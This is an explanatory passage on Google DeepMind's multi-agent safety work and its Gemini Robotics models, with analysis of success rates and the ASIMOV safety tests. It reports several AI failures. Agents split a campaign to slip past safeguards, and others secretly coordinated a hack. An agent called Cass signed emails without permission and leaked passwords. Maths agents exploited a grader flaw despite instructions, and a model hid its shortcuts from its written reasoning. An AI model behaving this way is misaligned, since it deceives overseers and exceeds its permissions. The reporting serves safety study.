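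The notes also link to CodeMender, which *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) presents as an agent that automatically improves code security. Software flaws take developers a long time to find and fix, so an agent that does both could help defenders a lot. But attackers can also use an agent's ability to find flaws, and they need only one unfixed flaw.

A hacking group has already divided a campaign among several sub-agents to get past a model's safeguards, Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. The delegation paper had described in general terms how each part of a harmful job can look innocent to the agent that receives it, so that only someone who sees all the parts can see the harm. Anderson also describes a group of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. He concludes that individually safe agents don't necessarily make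 a safe group.

The October 2026 episode on watermarking covered another kind of misuse, passing off AI output as something else. It discussed SynthID, Google's invisible marks for tracing AI-made content, and SynthID Bio, which marks AI-designed protein sequences without changing their biological function.

### Cass, the mathematics agents and the research fund

Fry had tried an agent with real powers a month before the Tomašev episode. In a 20-minute film released in May 2026, she gave everyday jobs to an agent called Cass, which ran on OpenClaw, a tool for building agents. Developers helped her. Status-Q's *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* recommends the film to anyone too nervous to try an agent themselves. *Dr Hannah Fry's AI Agent Experiment*, by the podcasters Denhard and Wagstaffe, gives the fullest written account.

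Cass emailed a local MP about a pothole and signed Fry's name without her explicit permission. It used about $100 of computing to save 50p on a bulk order of paperclips. Captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, stopped it completing some transactions. Most seriously, it gave away keys and passwords when someone used social engineering on it.

A film about one agent can't show how often agents fail, and it isn't a test of Gemini because the account doesn't identify the model behind Cass. But the events closely match the delegation paper, which uses sending an external email as an example of an action that can't be undone and needs stricter control. The paper also says that some tasks are too small to be worth delegating with all the proper checks. Even without those checks, the paperclips cost well over a hundred times what they saved. The passwords show most clearly why an agent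 should have access only to what its job requires. Denhard and Wagstaffe say that, for now, the user is liable when an agent like this causes damage.

Clark describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 problems to a group of 100 mathematics agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and told them not to cheat. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read every successful solution in a shared library. In the first 57 minutes they correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34.

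The trick spread through the shared library, where agents could read each false proof that had passed. The contest rules also helped it spread. A problem disappeared from the list once any agent had an accepted answer, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. Some also saw false proofs pass and concluded that the warning about cheating was a bluff.

Nine agents used the exploit readily, five more joined after hesitating, 24 refused and raised the alarm, and 62 never noticed it. Of the 38 that knew about the exploit, 14 cheated, or 37%. The rate across all 100 agents was 14%, but that includes the 62 that never had to choose. Even the 37% figure isn't a reliable rate, since this was a single run and the agents influenced one another.

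The result complicates the worry about monoculture. All 100 agents ran on the same model, yet they behaved very differently, perhaps because they saw different messages at different times. But they shared a grader, and one flaw in it spoiled nearly half of the results. Mathematics should have been an easy case. The delegation paper gives mathematical proofs as an example of work that agents can hand over without trusting each other, because a machine can check the answer. That holds only if the checker is sound. The agents that objected to the cheating could not remove false proofs, and their reports went to an inbox that nobody was watching at the time.

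In June 2026, Google DeepMind joined other funders in offering up to $10 million for research on how agents behave in groups. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the company acknowledged that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation and that the tools to predict sudden changes in a group don't yet exist. The partners include Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, where Anderson works, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They asked for proposals on realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, the systems agents use to establish identity and reputation, and ways to oversee agents already in use.

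In *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start*, Heaven reports that Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, saw a new class of risk in agents that act without human oversight and take instructions from other agents. Heaven points out that Google had made agents a centrepiece of its developer conference the month before. The company was therefore promoting agents to the public while paying for basic research into what they might do together. Applications for the research funding closed on 8 August, more than six weeks after Tomašev's episode came out, and the funders planned to announce the awards in the autumn.

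## Gemini Robotics: how the robots work and how their safety is tested

Fry first went into DeepMind's robotics laboratory for an episode released in August 2019. The robot arms there were learning to pick up plastic bricks, a task people find fairly easy. In its description of the episode, Google DeepMind told listeners to expect something more prosaic than science-fiction robots. Fry's interviewees included Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, who both worked on AI safety, and the episode covered how to use AI safely in the real world.

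She returned for the second season. Whistledown's listing for the 2022 episode mentions robots trying to learn new skills independently, researchers who trained robots at home during lockdown, and a robotic football team. Fry also looked into why so many robot demonstrations are "faking it". The listing doesn't give her findings, but a robot video can easily mislead without forged footage. A person may be steering the robot by remote control, or engineers may have programmed each movement for objects in exactly those positions. Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, has written that most robots still work in one of these two ways (Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A video may also show only the best of many attempts. A robot that succeeds 40% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five takes, and viewers who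 see only the successful take can't tell how often the robot failed.

### From an instruction to a movement

By the time Fry interviewed Parada in May 2025, the robots ran on Gemini. Google DeepMind had announced two models that March, both based on Gemini 2.0. One is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and instructions and outputs robot movements. The other specialises in embodied reasoning, which means reasoning about objects, space and physical consequences in order to act in the world. The company's description of the episode refers to a two-system approach of "slow and fast thinking" that combines complex reasoning with quick, reactive movement.

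The action model has no separate program for grasping or lifting. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*, described it as Gemini with physical actions added as a new kind of output. In a simple version of such a model, the output is a list of numbers that sets how far each joint turns and how far the gripper closes. The robot moves a little, the cameras take new pictures, and the model uses them to produce the next list. This lets the robot recover when an object slips or somebody moves it, whereas a pre-programmed arm would close its gripper where the object used to be.

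Training resembles the imitation stage of an ordinary Gemini model, but the model also copies recorded robot movements. Most of the movement data for the first version came from ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot. Such data is scarce because the internet has few recordings of joint angles. Training starts from Gemini because it already has some idea of what a banana is and which way up a cup should go. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on the first version, cites a 2023 paper on an earlier model, RT-2, whose title expresses the hope that these models "transfer web knowledge to robotic control".

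The two models work together most clearly in version 1.5, which the company released in September 2025, four months after Parada's interview. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, Parada (2025) gave the example of asking a robot to sort objects into compost, recycling and rubbish according to local rules. The embodied-reasoning model plans the task. It looks up the rules with Google Search, examines the objects through the cameras and selects a bin for each. It then sends the action model one step at a time in ordinary language, perhaps "put the can in the blue bin". The action model turns this into arm movements, while the embodied-reasoning model estimates whether the step has succeeded and chooses the next one.

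This arrangement can fail in at least two ways. The planner may misread the rules on greasy pizza boxes, so that the arm moves the box correctly but puts it in the wrong bin, or the arm may drop a can that the planner assigned to the right bin. Information can also be lost between the two models, as it was when the booking agent never received the word "refundable" from the assistant. If the planner detects a crack in a glass but sends only "pick up the glass", the action model has to detect the crack itself.

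The planner is slower because reasoning takes time. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* says developers can set how long the model reasons, giving it more time to plan an assembly job and less when it only has to point at something. This control is sensible, but the right setting depends on what is happening in the room, since a robot that can take ten seconds to decide where a jumper goes has to decide much faster whether to stop.

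Version 1.5 also gave the action model some ability to reason. When asked to sort laundry by colour, it first works out that white clothes go in the white bin and the rest in the black one. It then picks a step, such as putting the red jumper in the black bin, and finally a detail of the motion, such as moving the jumper closer to make it easier to lift. Parada wrote that this helps the model break long tasks into short pieces and makes its decisions more transparent. But a robot's explanation may be incomplete even when it is useful to an engineer. In Google's accident with Argon, a training penalty led a model to leave its shortcuts out of its written reasoning.

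The other addition was learning across different robots. Parada reported that Apollo, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, and a pair of Franka arms could perform tasks that the company had shown only to ALOHA 2 in training, and that the reverse was also true. If this is generally true, it eases the shortage of data considerably, because data from each robot can help train the others.

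### What the robots can do, and how often

Fry and Parada spent more than seven minutes of the 45-minute episode on videos of the robots, according to the chapter list. They also discussed robots tying shoelaces and adapting to new situations, and the "sim2real gap" between how robots perform in simulation and in reality. Robots can practise cheaply in simulation without breaking anything, but a simulator only approximates the way cloth folds or a plastic bag sticks to itself, so a skill learned there may fail on a real table. In December 2025 the company released a film of Fry touring the laboratory with Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics. No transcript of the film appears to be public. Fry would have seen only a handful of trials on the tour, even if a robot handled every unfamiliar object in front of her.

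The company's claims at the time were mostly comparisons. Parada wrote in March 2025 that Gemini Robotics "more than doubles performance" compared with the best competing action models on a test of how well models cope with new objects, instructions and surroundings. That is a real advance, and testing on new situations is the right way to rule out memorised movements. But a model could more than double its competitors' performance by scoring 41% against their 20% or 91% against their 45%, and only the second score would make a robot of much use in a kitchen.

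The same announcement said the model could "tackle" folding origami and packing a snack into a ziplock bag. Sixteen months later, the company gave success rates for a newer model, Gemini Robotics 2. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, which collected the figures from other outlets, the model could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time, tie a rubbish bag 44% of the time and seal a ziplock bag 40% of the time. So a robot that "can" do a task may still fail at it more than half the time. The figures don't show that the robots had got worse, because packing a bag and sealing one are different jobs, and the hands may have differed too.

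Part of the difficulty comes from the hands. Gemini Robotics 2 can control a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, or separate ways its joints can move. If each could only go forward, go back or stay still, the hand would have about 31 billion possible moves at every moment, compared with three for a gripper that only opens and closes. Rao said at the July launch that true dexterity remained a distant goal, and that robots learn much less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

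Long tasks make reliability harder still. Parada wrote in July 2026 that the robots could now carry out sequences lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions. If a robot got each of 300 decisions right 99.5% of the time and couldn't correct mistakes, it would finish the task only about 22% of the time. Retrying can make a robot much more reliable. One that seals a bag on 40% of attempts would succeed 78% of the time with up to three tries, provided that the attempts were independent, the bag survived and the robot could detect when it had failed.

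The company tests the planner's ability to judge this. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes two such tests. In one, the model watches a video of a task and places each frame in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. ER 2 (the "ER" stands for embodied reasoning) was right 57.4% of the time, ahead of the other models tested. Guessing would give about 20% if the bands were equally common. The score counts all errors equally, though choosing a neighbouring band is much less serious than taking a half-tied bag for a finished one. In the other test, the model has to find the moment when something important happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size could easily overfill a cup, though it would hardly matter for a light bulb.

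Hansen and Xu also tested the planner in three set-ups, with its instructions carried out by a real action model, a simulated one, or a person operating the robot remotely. The test with a person is particularly useful for showing developers which of the two models to improve, because a competent operator rarely makes mistakes, so most failures must come from the plan. ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three set-ups.

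Google DeepMind released its newest action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. The fullest account of its results from outside the company is *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). The company tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. The increases in success rate must be relative, at least at the top of the range, because a rate can't rise by 100 percentage points unless it starts at zero. A 100% increase would, for example, take a success rate from 40% to 80%.

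The company also tested the system on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. An embodied-reasoning model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%, which is the best evidence so far that the robots can do useful work outside the company's laboratory.

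As 凤凰网 pointed out, though, the company didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The number of trials matters a lot because with 24 successes in 25, the robot's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, whereas 960 in 1,000 would put it between about 95% and 97%. What counts as one success matters too. If the figure is for single brackets and a container holds ten, only about two containers in three would be entirely right.

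On its product page for the model, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind goes further and promises "human-level dexterity". In July, Parada had said the company was still working towards human-level dexterity, and Rao had called true dexterity distant. The company may have made fast progress in three and a half months, but a doubled success rate doesn't show how the robots compare with people. To support the claim, the company would need to test people and robots on the same bags and bows and compare their failures and times.

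### Physical safety and the ASIMOV tests

Fry and Parada spent five minutes of their conversation on safety, and no transcript of Parada's answers appears to be public. But Parada had described the company's layered approach in writing ten weeks earlier. The bottom layer consists of the traditional protections of robotics, which avoid collisions, limit how hard a robot can press on something and keep a moving robot balanced. These are part of each robot's own control system, and the Gemini models connect to them. The layer above involves judging whether an action is safe in its context, which the company calls semantic safety.

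The upper layer is necessary because a gentle movement can still be dangerous. If a robot slowly sets a plastic bowl on a hot stove, it hits nobody and uses very little force, so the lower layer would not stop it. The robot also needs the lower layer's limit on force, which protects people even when the language model's interpretation of the scene is completely wrong.

One of the company's ideas for the upper layer was a "Robot Constitution", a set of rules inspired by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which helped a language model choose safer tasks. By 2025 the team could generate such rules automatically from data, and people could then edit them. Because the rules are in plain language, a safety officer can read them. In March 2025 the company released the ASIMOV dataset so that researchers could measure whether models apply such rules properly.

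The upgraded version covers more rare situations and adds videos and new types of question. According to its project page, *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, the researchers start from written narratives and safety constraints and use generative models to turn them into realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. They then test whether a model perceives the risk, reasons about it correctly and triggers an intervention. Using generated video is sensible because filming a real toddler reaching for a pan would be dangerous. However, a model could do well by learning what generated accidents look like.

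The researchers also trained models to reason explicitly about a particular robot's limits, which produced the best results on following safety constraints. Parada likewise reported that reasoning contributed significantly to ER 1.5's scores. Google said that ER 1.5 had become better at refusing plans that exceed the weight a robot can carry. To do this when a warehouse robot has to lift a box, the model needs the box's weight, but a full box often looks the same as an empty one.

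Because dangerous moments are rare in a home, a model that scores well on questions like these could still give mostly false alarms, as with the phones in Fry's wrapped presents. The owner might well switch the alarms off.

Acting safely also requires more than judging a scene correctly. In a test, somebody has already chosen the clip, pointed the camera at the hazard and asked about it. A robot at work has to detect the hazard while doing something else, perhaps with its own arm blocking the view. It then has to decide what to do in time, and the lower layer has to carry out the decision. ER 2's average error in finding the important moment in a video was 0.96 seconds, during which a person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 1.3 metres. The error measures accuracy, not reaction time, but the distance gives a sense of how much a second matters.

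### Whole bodies and disguised requests

These problems became more pressing in July 2026, when Gemini Robotics 2 extended the company's control of humanoids from the upper body to the whole body. Told to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf, Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin. A walking robot can hurt people anywhere it goes, while an arm bolted to a table can hurt only those within its reach. Freezing the arm is usually safe, but a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall on someone.

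The company's new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing action. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to its tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Rewarding requests for help is good because it gives the planner an option between obeying and refusing. The company also tested how well the planner detects people. Hansen and Xu reported that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when somebody was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. They also reported that it beat ER 1.6 and competing models on human proximity and on following safety instructions. That ranking doesn't show how often the robot fails to stop and at what distance, which someone standing next to it would want to know.

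People may also deliberately try to talk a robot into doing harm. To test for this, the company released another set of tests, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5. It consists of several hundred harmful prompts disguised as normal requests, across dozens of kinds of situation. According to 凤凰网, ER 2 resisted 82% of them. Gemini 4 Argon, the general-purpose model, resisted 99.5%, but that score doesn't directly measure the safety of Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the arms. Because the list of prompts is fixed, the test also can't show what happens when an attacker keeps rewording a request until one version works.

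The company's terms of use are more cautious than its announcements. Parada wrote in July that the goal was AI that can "work alongside humans". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card published the same day, requires users to exercise discretion before using the robotics models in commercial or public settings. It forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare, transport and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. A strict reading would exclude many of the jobs people want a humanoid to do, such as helping a frail person out of a chair.
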